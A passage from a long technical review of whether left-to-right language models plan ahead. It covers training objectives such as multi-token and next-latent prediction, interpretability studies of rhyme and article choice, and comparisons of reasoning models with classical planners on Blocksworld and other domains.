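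The gains on code don't prove that the models planned better. Two-token training also made small models better at repeating a name from earlier in a story, which requires no planning. A more certain benefit was speed, since the extra heads can draft tokens for speculative decoding, which made generation up to three times as fast.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from late 2024, uses a different version of multi-token prediction. An extra module combines the model's internal state at one position with the true next token, then predicts the token after that. After training, developers can drop the module or use it to draft tokens for speculative decoding. On the path-star graph, the module would receive 40 before predicting 3, so it could use the same shortcut as an ordinary model. Good results with separate heads may therefore not carry over to DeepSeek's design.

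Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* that multi-token prediction is now common in leading models, and give DeepSeek-V3 as their example. Developers may have adopted it only for faster generation, so its wide use doesn't show that they wanted to improve planning.

### Learning to work backwards

Huang and colleagues tested separate prediction heads on several planning puzzles, using only the first head to generate answers. On star graphs with two arms and five nodes per path, accuracy with next-token training stayed at 50% however much data they used. Training the model to predict one additional token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 training examples.

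Another experiment used a binary tree, in which every node on the path before the goal branches in two. Knowing the previous node no longer reveals the next one, so the shortcut disappears. On this task, next-token training improved with more data and larger models. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited, so its extra targets must do more than block the shortcut.

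Two other puzzles have less regular solutions. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50 by calculating 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. In 3-SAT, it must find true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, by the number of tokens predicted in training:

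| Puzzle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 60.3 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 62.1 | 62.8 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| 3-SAT | 10.4 | 28.2 | 69.5 | 63.1 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 87.5 |

The rise on 3-SAT is striking because satisfiability was the earlier example of what left-to-right models can't represent when formulas grow without limit. On these small formulas, a left-to-right model can represent a good solution method, but the usual training doesn't produce it. The gain on Countdown is much smaller, so the benefit depends heavily on the problem.

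To explain the gains, Huang and colleagues analyzed a simplified two-layer transformer on a graph with two arms and three nodes per path. They prove that multi-token prediction teaches it to work backwards. The first layer finds the goal, and the second finds the node whose edge leads there. The head for the second token gives the first layer its own training signal, so that layer can learn separately. With next-token training, the signals for the two layers depend on each other, and neither layer is much use until the other has learned its part.

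The proof covers a very small case, which Bachmann and Nagarajan expected an ordinary transformer to learn easily with next-token training. Huang and colleagues found better evidence in a standard eight-layer transformer, which showed similar attention patterns on graphs with five arms.

### Training a summary of the future

Hu and colleagues' belief state transformer takes a different approach. One encoder reads the text so far from left to right, and another reads a later part of the text from right to left. From both, the model predicts the token just after the first part and the token just before the second:

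L = − log P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁…xₜ, xₜ₊ₖ…x_T) − log P(xₜ₊ₖ₋₁ | x₁…xₜ, xₜ₊ₖ…x_T)

Training repeats this for many pairs of beginnings and endings. During generation, the ending is empty, and the model writes from left to right as usual. A belief state is a summary of the text so far that contains everything needed to generate the rest with the right probabilities. Hu and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained model of this kind forms one, whereas perfect next-token prediction doesn't guarantee it. (An ordinary transformer can do without such a summary because it can always look back at the text.)

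The belief state transformer solved graphs with two arms and paths of 5 or 20 nodes, and with five arms and paths of 5 nodes. Removing either the backward encoder or the prediction of the previous token brought accuracy back to chance. The model also did better than a standard fill-in-the-middle method at writing children's stories toward a given ending. All these experiments were small. The method also takes a lot of compute, because a text of T tokens has on the order of T² pairs of beginnings and endings.

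Next-latent prediction pursues the same goal at lower cost. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train a small additional network to predict the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. If hₜ is the state at position t and f is the small network, the loss is roughly

L = next-token loss + λ × distance between f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁) and hₜ₊₁

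where λ sets the weight of the second term. A third term compares the token probabilities that the predicted and actual states lead to. The small network cannot look back at the text. To predict the state after 40 in the example, it needs the state at 5 to contain information about what follows 40. DeepSeek's module has no such restriction, and Teoh and colleagues warn that letting the small network attend to the full history would remove the pressure to form a summary.

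In their path-star tests, next-latent prediction stayed close to 100% on all three graphs, the largest of which had seven arms and paths of seven nodes. The belief state transformer began to fail on the largest graph. Multi-token prediction did worse than next-latent prediction, even though its heads predicted as far ahead as the goal. This multi-token result conflicts with Huang and colleagues' findings less than it seems to, because these graphs were larger and the models had only 200,000 training examples.

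Teoh and colleagues also compared the methods on Countdown and on ordinary web text. In these comparisons, multi-token prediction predicts one extra token, and next-latent prediction predicts one step ahead. The perplexities are for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Training method | Countdown (%) | Perplexity on web text | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
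| Next token | 33.1 | 10.52 | 3.09 |
| Multi-token | 39.2 | 10.90 | 2.80 |
| Belief state | 42.3 | too costly to test | 0.89 |
| Next-latent | 54.8 | 10.83 | 3.09 |

With seven more tokens to predict, multi-token prediction scored 57.3% on Countdown, nearly as high as the 58.7% for next-latent prediction over the same distance. These scores are not comparable with those of Huang and colleagues, because the two teams set up the puzzle differently.

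Both methods made the model worse at predicting the next token, though next-latent prediction did less harm. In a separate test on short stories, the internal states of models trained with belief-state or multi-token objectives were also less useful for predicting the next token. This is probably because the network has limited capacity, and what it uses for later tokens isn't available for the next one. However, perplexity improved on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from its wider context. It fell from 20.26 to 18.34 with two extra tokens and to 17.83 with next-latent prediction over two steps.

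On a set of multiple-choice tests, models trained with next-token, multi-token and next-latent objectives all averaged between 58.7% and 59.2%. If next-token training seriously limited ordinary language skills, changing the objective should have made a bigger difference. But multiple-choice tests require little planning, and the models were small by current standards.

### Looking ahead before each choice

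The remedies so far change only training, while latent lookahead also gives the model more computation during generation. In *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), the model pauses at chosen positions and feeds its internal state back in as if it were the next token, repeating this several times without committing to any actual tokens. Training teaches the first of these states to predict the next token, the second the one after, and so on. Each state can use information from the states before and after it, so a prediction about a later token can change the choice of the next one.

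Sudoku shows why this is useful. Suppose the first empty cell of a row could contain 1 or 3, but a later cell in the same row can only contain 3. A model that fills in the cells in order has to notice the later cell before it can be sure that the first is 1. Noci and colleagues compared latent lookahead with next-token training and with pause tokens, which give the model extra positions to compute in but no future tokens to predict there. All three used a two-layer transformer, and the scores are percentages of problems solved:

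| Task | Next token | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| Finding which of two nodes a root connects to | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Maze | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

Pause tokens brought part of the improvement on 4×4 Sudoku but none on 9×9. Noci and colleagues also tested a variant that fed its states back in the same way but trained only the last of them to predict a token. It too beat next-token training on Sudoku, so the gains come partly from the extra computation and partly from learning to predict the later tokens. Using a deeper network did not achieve the same result, since a 32-layer transformer with ordinary training solved only 80.0% of the 4×4 puzzles. The method is slow because each additional state requires another pass through the network, during both training and generation. Noci and colleagues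 also added the method to two pretrained models, OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion. On mathematics and logic problems, the results were mixed and on the whole no better than with ordinary fine-tuning, and the models seemed to have trouble learning to look ahead after pretraining.

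## Do trained models work out later words in advance?

Ordinary next-token training can produce some lookahead without any of these changes. Later positions in a transformer can use the internal states of earlier ones, so training can strengthen a computation at one position because it helps predict tokens several positions later.

### How the next-token loss rewards preparation

A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, but imagine a separate copy θᵢ at each position i. Let ℓⱼ be the loss for the prediction made at position j. The gradient for the shared parameters adds up the effect of every copy on every loss it can influence:

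gradient = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, for all j ≥ i

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at the current position, while those with j > i improve later predictions by changing the internal states those predictions use. In the path-star puzzle, the shortcut makes the j > i terms nearly vanish.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two ways an early computation can help a model predict later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position only because later positions will need it. With breadcrumbs, the features that help predict the current token happen to help with later ones too. For example, a model that detects that a text is in French can use this to predict the next word and every word after it.

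To separate the two, Wu and colleagues removed the terms with j > i, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still use the internal states of earlier positions, but training never adjusts those states to improve later predictions. If it does much worse than an ordinary model, pre-caching must matter.

They first built a task that favors pre-caching. A small network reads a series of random numbers, each with a switch that is on with probability p. When the switch is off, the correct output is the current number x. When it is on, the correct output is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The easiest method is to compute and store each sine as its number arrives, although the current output doesn't depend on it. With p at 1%, the network never needs about 90% of the sines. Ordinary training still taught it to store them, and its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10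 under myopic training. Always answering zero would give an error of about 1.26.

On real text the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained models with the smallest GPT-2 design (124 million parameters) on web passages cut to 64 tokens. The ordinary model had a loss of 3.28 per token and the myopic one 3.40 (perplexities of about 27 and 30). A model that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context, mostly from breadcrumbs. It was slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where there is little earlier preparation to use.

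In a second experiment, on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size. These models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so some of the gap may come from switching methods partway. But even the largest was small by current standards, and the trend suggests that small models are a poor guide to how much large ones prepare for later words.

### What probes can and can't show

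Researchers also use probes to look for future words inside a trained model. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something, such as the token three positions ahead, from a model's internal state. In *Future Lens* (2023), Koyena Pal and colleagues used probes to recover several upcoming tokens from a single internal state, though they did not call this planning.

Predicting a model's later tokens with a probe does not by itself show that the model planned them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, but writing them requires no planning. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses.

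Breadcrumbs may explain much of what probes find in ordinary text. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined which features of Google's Gemma 2 help a probe predict up to five tokens ahead. Features that developed in training to help with later tokens contributed less to these predictions than features that help with the next token.

These probes also have a short range. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), which tested models writing a chain of thought, the correct token was among a probe's top five predictions more than half the time for only the next two tokens. Probes predicted further ahead only in tasks with a regular pattern, such as parity.

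Probes can predict further ahead if they predict something less specific than a word. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories. They divided each story into main events and labeled whether each event changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes trained on the models' internal states predicted these labels better than chance at least four events ahead. But a reader can often guess what kind of event comes next from the story so far, and the probes were significantly better than similar classifiers trained on numerical summaries of the text alone only for the next event.

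Hanna and Ameisen therefore propose a stricter standard. An internal state counts as a plan if it causes the model to write both a particular later word and the words that lead up to it. Testing this requires changing the state and observing what the model writes.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The best-known test of this kind is in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have improvised, writing most of the line before choosing a final word that rhymed and made sense.

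To trace what happened, the researchers approximated part of the network with 30 million simpler units called features, many of which respond to a recognizable word or idea. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line.

The researchers then changed those features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit". When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" taken from another poem, the line was likely to end in "green". This change affected the last word only when made at the newline, not at other tokens.

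The features also influenced the words in between. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which led the model to write "like" before "a starving rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features removed the comparison.

To see how general this was, Lindsey and colleagues added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases, sometimes breaking the rhyme to do so. For example, after a first line ending in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

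But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may have improvised in the others, or the method may have missed the plan. More broadly, they say their tools gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are ones where the tools worked.

In 2026 Anthropic repeated the carrot example on a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues). The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. The description at the newline mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt a state from each version of the description,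 and shifted the model's state by the difference. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", though some of the lines were odd. The descriptions can include invented details, so the changed endings are better evidence of planning than the descriptions are.

### Do other models choose rhymes early?

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". While the model processed the "fright" version, they replaced its internal state at one token with the state from the "fear" version. They then checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". The table shows how often the copied state changed the rhyme, in percent, when they replaced it in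 every layer:

| Model | Copied at last word of first line | Copied at newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma 3 27B behaved like Claude. In every other model, changing the newline altered the rhyme at most 7% of the time. Yet probes found information about the coming rhyme at the newline in the largest model of each family, including the Qwen and Llama models in the table. Except in Gemma 3 27B, that information didn't determine the rhyme, and the models instead used the last word of the first line while writing the second.

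In Gemma 3 27B, the relevant information moves to the newline around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions, carry most of it there. Changing what they passed to the newline redirected 57% of rhymes, while replacing the newline's entire state at the most effective layer redirected 63%. These rates come from only five pairs of lines, though the contrast with the other models is large.

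Researchers disagree about whether looking back to the last word counts as planning. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) argue that it can. They took the average internal state at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to a single token. In 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, doing this at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme of the second. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

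Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in that word. The model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line had made that rhyme more likely. They conclude that planning is universal, even in models with 1 billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a different conclusion about five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Steering the larger models toward a new rhyme succeeded about 40% of the time and also changed the words before it. But the steered models produced the new rhyme just as often after the words they had originally written, so the changed words didn't make it easier to reach. The researchers also traced the computation and found that the models usually wrote most of the line with little planning and retrieved the rhyme sound only near the end.

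In their tests, Maar and colleagues compared a line's effect on the rhyme with chance, while Hanna and Ameisen compared it with the effect of the original line. Steering at the last word of the first line may simply change which word the model treats as the line's ending, and even a model that improvises without planning ahead would then rhyme with the new word. An effect from steering at the newline is stronger evidence of an early choice, but Maar and colleagues found a large effect there only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

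### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Grammar requires planning over a much shorter distance. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the model has to work out the noun before it can choose between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen found that the smallest Qwen3 models always chose "a", whereas the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" more than 80% of the time when it was correct. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Suppressing such features made the model worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them fivefold helped in cases where it had failed to do so.

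One possible objection is that the features for "accountant" raise the probability of "an" directly, because the two words are so closely associated. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by strengthening the noun's features while holding all the others fixed. The effect on "an" was much weaker than when the other features could change, so most of the effect must pass through those features, such as ones that promote "an".

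Counting gave similar results. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model needs the answer, 1, to choose "is" over "are". Smaller models could work out the answer but still wrote "there are 1 dog". Maar and colleagues found evidence of the same kind of planning in all 23 of their models. Steering them toward a different noun at the end of a question changed the article they chose in the answer. So small models may have the mechanism but not use it reliably.

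When writing code, a model can switch between planning and improvising within a single answer. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) examines Gemma 2 2B on basic Python problems. In one, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. The model wrote a comma after the list's name because it still had to specify the 1. When the researchers suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test. Other tokens in the same set of problems did not depend on a later token in this way. The model also improvised the carrot couplet, which it ended with "a crunchy habit", as features for "habit" affected only the final word.

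### Size and training

Hanna and Ameisen's results suggest that larger models plan more, but that the ability to write toward a word develops later than the ability to choose one. Planning several tokens ahead was rare even in their largest model, though it sometimes appeared in short phrases. For instance, a feature for "night" could be active before the model wrote "in the night". Size alone doesn't explain the results, since Gemma 3 27B used the newline and Llama 3.1 70B did not.

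Changing the training objective seems to have a limited effect on planning. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed models' internal states into short codes and measured how much the codes before an answer revealed about those for later tokens. How far ahead the codes were informative depended mainly on the task. The range was longer when the task required looking ahead, as in finding a path, and short when only local grammar mattered. Multi-token prediction made models only modestly less focused on the next token, which fits its uneven gains on ordinary text.

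Post-training may matter more. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models trained to follow instructions than in the pretrained versions. Nainani and colleagues saw planning in both the pretrained and instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B, but the pretrained one carried out its plans less successfully, so instruction training seems to improve an existing ability. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning could further encourage planning, because a model that writes "a" when the next word should be "accountant" would have to continue from its mistake.

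### Choosing an ending is not comparing plans

Suppressing a feature and adding one provide different evidence. When researchers suppress the "rabbit" features and the model stops writing "rabbit", those features must have been helping to produce the word. Adding a "green" feature shows only that it can control the line when someone inserts it. Ma and Rui acknowledge a similar limit to their own method, since copying a state into Gemma 3 27B may reveal a route the model can use without showing how much it relies on that route in normal writing.

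A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. Jung and colleagues' probes predicted the next event best in Gemma 4 31B, but steering the model along the direction they found did not change its stories as intended. The same method changed how often relationships shifted in OLMo 3.1 32B's stories, with some loss of quality. Steering may fail because the model does not use the direction the probe found, or because the plan is spread over many tokens and layers. A model could also look ahead without settling on a particular later word, because a correct next-token probability already accounts for every possible continuation.

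Even the clearest rhyme results show less than the word "planning" may suggest. Claude 3.5 Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" active before it began the line, but these are possible endings, not complete lines. The model could have picked the word more strongly associated with carrots and then written toward it. To compare plans, it would have to work out a line for each ending and choose the better one. Such a comparison would need information about the alternatives, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that models retain information about correct continuations they don't go on to write. Their measurements can't show whether the models compare those continuations.

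A more demanding test would change what one option leads to without changing its immediate appeal, then check whether the model's first step changed. The path-star puzzle comes close to this because its prompt gives the ending and the model only has to work out how to reach it. In the couplet, Claude had to find the ending too.

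## How well do left-to-right models solve planning problems?

A couplet can turn out well without any plan, so AI researchers use stricter tests. They define a planning problem by an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and effects, which change the state. A plan is a list of actions that leads from the initial state to one that meets the goal. A simple program can check a plan by applying its actions in order.

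### Three blocks on a table

The most common test is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges towers of blocks. It has four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| pick up X | X is on the table with nothing on it; the hand is empty | the hand holds X |
| put down X | the hand holds X | X is on the table |
| stack X on Y | the hand holds X; nothing is on Y | X is on Y |
| unstack X from Y | X is on Y with nothing on it; the hand is empty | the hand holds X |

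Here is a small problem that caused trouble for planning programs in the early 1970s:

```
Start:   C            Goal:   A
         A   B                B
                              C
```

The goal has two parts, A on B and B on C. A program that starts with "A on B" unstacks C, puts it down, picks up A and stacks it on B. These four actions achieve one part of the goal. But the hand can't pick up B while A is on top of it, so the program has to take A off, move B onto C and put A back on B, for a total of ten actions. Starting with "B on C" is no better, because it buries A under two blocks.

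The shortest plan has six actions: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. The ten-action plan starts with the same two actions, but its third action is to pick up A instead of B. This allows A to be stacked on B sooner, which achieves part of the goal, but A must later be removed so that B can be stacked on C.

Blocksworld problems can also be solved without lookahead by putting every block on the table and then building each tower from the bottom up. This method always works, though the plan is often longer than necessary. A model that uses it only has to keep track of the blocks. General-purpose planners aren't given the method and have to search through the possible arrangements, which number 13 with three blocks, 501 with five and about 59 million with ten.

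### The record up to 2024

In 2022 Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University created PlanBench, a set of planning tests for language models. Its best-known part has 600 Blocksworld problems with 3 to 5 blocks and plans of 2 to 16 actions. A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the usual terms with unrelated words, so one object might "crave" another instead of standing on it. The problems are otherwise identical, and the change does not affect a classical planner, a program that searches for plans using only the formal rules.

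The table shows results from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) for prompts without a worked example. Fast Downward is a classical planner.

| Model | Ordinary words (%) | Renamed (%) | Cost per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5 | 0 | $0.65 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.3 | 0 | $1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6 | 0.8 | not reported |
| o1-mini | 56.6 | 19.1 | $3.69 |
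| o1-preview | 97.8 | 52.8 | $42.12 |
| Fast Downward | 100 | 100 | almost nothing |

The first three models answered without reasoning at length. Explaining in the prompt how to translate the strange words back hardly helped, and GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the renamed problems. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that such models mostly retrieved plans resembling those in their training text.

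OpenAI's o1 models, released in September 2024, write a long chain of thought before answering. The smaller model, o1-mini, solved fewer ordinary problems than Llama but 115 renamed ones to Llama's 5, so familiar wording can't explain its success. The larger model, o1-preview, solved only 23.6% of problems with 6 to 20 blocks that needed at least 20 actions. When the researchers made the goal impossible, it recognized this in 27% of cases and wrote a full plan in 54%. It took 40 seconds per ordinary problem, compared with about a quarter of a second for Fast Downward.

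### Frontier models against classical planners

*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared three reasoning models with LAMA, a strong classical planner. The comparison used 360 newly generated tasks from eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a program checked every plan. LAMA had 30 minutes per task. The comparison also used a version of the tasks in which random strings replaced all the names.

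| Planner or model | Tasks solved, ordinary words | Tasks solved, renamed |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA overall, but each did better in different domains. In a domain where an agent collects spanners and then tightens nuts at a gate, GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks and LAMA solved only 15. In another, which requires coordinating several planetary rovers, GPT-5 solved 14 and LAMA solved 34. The models also produced several correct plans of more than 500 actions.

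In a May 2026 update, Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 ordinary tasks, while the best classical planner they tested solved 234. Developers have released newer models since, so Gemini's score probably understates what current models can do.

However, the models need far more computation than LAMA, which ran on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialized chips. Partly for such reasons, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, favor using language models to write planning programs, which can solve problems with little or no further help from the model.

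*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) examines how long plans are as well as whether they work. In one set of problems, Gemini 3 Pro had to take up to 220 blocks, each from a different tower, and stack them in a given order. It found the shortest possible plan for some problems with more than 100 blocks to stack, whereas the planner LAMA, from about 25 blocks, either failed or produced plans that were increasingly longer than necessary. Another planner, which guarantees shortest plans, solved none of the problems within its 60-second limit.

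This comparison somewhat favors Gemini. Every goal block stood in a separate tower, so uncovering each one in turn and then stacking them gives a shortest plan. A short program written for these problems could use the same method, but the classical planners did not have it built in. Bohnet and colleagues describe Gemini's successful plans as almost always optimal, yet they also report that it solved about 58% of these problems and found a shortest plan for only 21%.

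### Writing the search down

All these models still generate text from left to right. The main change is in what they write before the plan, which can include options they later abandon. They cannot erase a token once they have written it, but they can write that an attempt failed and start again from an earlier state.

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tested whether a model can learn this from examples. They used Countdown, the number puzzle from the earlier lookahead experiments. To make 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50, a written search might go like this:

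1. Try 90 − 50 = 40, which leaves 8, 20 and 40.
2. Try 40 − 20 = 20, which leaves 8 and 20.
3. No operation on 8 and 20 gives 24, so return to the start.
4. Try 90 × 8 = 720, which leaves 20, 50 and 720.
5. Try 50 − 20 = 30, and then 720 ÷ 30 = 24.

"Stream of Search" trained a transformer with 250 million parameters on 500,000 written-out searches for solutions to Countdown, a number puzzle. Twelve simple search programs produced the searches, which included failed attempts. The paper trained a second transformer on only the correct steps for the same problems. About 43% of the searches never reached a solution, so the first model saw far fewer correct answers, but it solved 51% of new problems, compared with 26% for the second. Both models used ordinary next-token training, so the difference came from the text they learned from. Most human writing resembles the second model's data, because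 authors usually publish the solution and leave out the failed attempts.

The first model also wrote much more for each problem, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. After further training on correctness, the search-trained models solved 36% of the training problems that the search programs had not solved, including some that none of the 12 programs could solve. But writing out a search quickly fills the context window, so Gandhi and colleagues limited the puzzles to four numbers because a search with five can take up to 60,000 tokens.

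Tools can take over part of this work. Göbel, Lorang and colleagues built a planning simulator that a language model can call. The model chooses one action at a time, receives the resulting state and can reset the simulator to try again. The simulator works out the position of every block, so the model can't fail by losing track of them.

### Rewarding complete attempts

Reasoning models learn to write useful intermediate steps mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which can also teach them to correct mistakes. A program checks only the final answer, but training makes the whole successful attempt more likely, including the intermediate steps.

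DeepSeek trained R1 with a method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. If attempt i receives reward rᵢ, each of its tokens gets the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the three-block problem and only one gives a valid plan. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Training raises the probability of every token in the successful attempt with a weight of 1.73, and lowers the probability of every token in the other three with a weight of 0.58. If all four attempts fail, every weight is zero, so the model can learn from a problem only if it already solves it occasionally.

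In the path-star puzzle, teacher forcing gives a model credit for following an arm correctly even if the model would have chosen the wrong arm on its own. If the reward instead depends on the complete attempt, a model that chooses the wrong arm gets none, however well it follows that arm.

### Does the written working describe a real search?

Kambhampati has argued against treating this working as a record of how a model finds its answer. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with small transformers trained to solve mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a search program had solved it, and the correct path. The researchers also trained models on data in which the search records had been swapped between mazes, so that each record was unrelated to its maze. These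 models found correct paths about as often as models trained on the original records, or more often.

So the intermediate steps a model writes can help it without being a valid argument for its answer. But this result comes from small models trained only on mazes, and it doesn't show that the steps large models write are usually irrelevant.

There is some evidence that it is relevant for Gemini. In one problem, Bohnet and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to put block b3 on block b16, when seven blocks stood on b3 and three on b16. Removing each of these ten blocks takes two actions, and moving b3 takes two more, so the shortest plan has 22 actions. The first action could be to remove b37, the block at the top of b3's tower. However, the prompt listed the blocks' positions in scrambled order, so the model had to trace the tower upward from b3 through six other blocks to find b37.

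This problem has the same structure as the path-star puzzle, with the table as the start node and the towers as arms. If a model lists the blocks from b3 upward, it can find each one with a single lookup, then use them in reverse order for the plan. A summary of Gemini's reasoning describes this kind of tracing. For successful plans, the length of the reasoning also grew steadily with the length of the shortest plan, by about 47 tokens per action, or roughly 1,000 tokens for this problem.

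The length of a model's working is, on its own, weak evidence of a step-by-step search, although Bohnet and colleagues interpret that steady growth this way. In the maze experiments, models often produced extremely long working for an empty maze, which a search program would solve almost immediately. Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that spreading one reward evenly over all tokens can encourage longer working.

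### Should models only propose plans?

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that left-to-right models cannot plan by themselves. It reports that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans across several domains worked, and argues that a system that takes constant time per token can't be doing principled reasoning. In tests on coloring graphs so that no two neighbors share a color, GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Letting it criticize its own answers made the results worse, because it rejected correct ones.

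In an approach called LLM-Modulo, a language model suggests a plan, and external programs check it and report any errors. The model then tries again until a plan passes. If the checkers have the right rules, any plan that passes is guaranteed to work, but the model may never find one. Valmeekam and colleagues cite tests from before o1 existed in which this approach solved 82% of a set of Blocksworld problems.

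The claim that these models can't plan by themselves no longer holds for problems like those in the LAMA comparison, where they had one attempt and no feedback. The constant-time argument applies only to a single token, because a model does more computation when it writes out more steps. Kambhampati and colleagues now describe reasoning models as having absorbed the checker's signal during training. This fairly describes how developers train them, but the model has no checker when it writes a new plan.

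There is still a strong case for checking the plans that language models write. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks. The best classical planner failed on 126, but classical planners return no plan when they fail, while language models usually return one that doesn't work. Checking a plan takes far less computation than writing one. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found that adding external checkers also improved o1's performance. Restricting a model's output as it writes can guarantee that a plan follows the rules.

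### Which failures come from token order?

Generating tokens from left to right is most likely to cause errors when a model has to give its plan immediately, because the first action can depend on a block at the far end of a tower. A model that writes out its reasoning first can trace the tower before choosing an action. Token order alone therefore probably explains few of the remaining failures, although none of these studies tested the same model with a different generation order.

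One of Gemini's weaknesses resembles the greedy mistake in the three-block problem. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, the model could no longer treat the towers separately. It still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. The model could have compared alternatives in its working, so this weakness looks more like the result of a limited search strategy than of token order.

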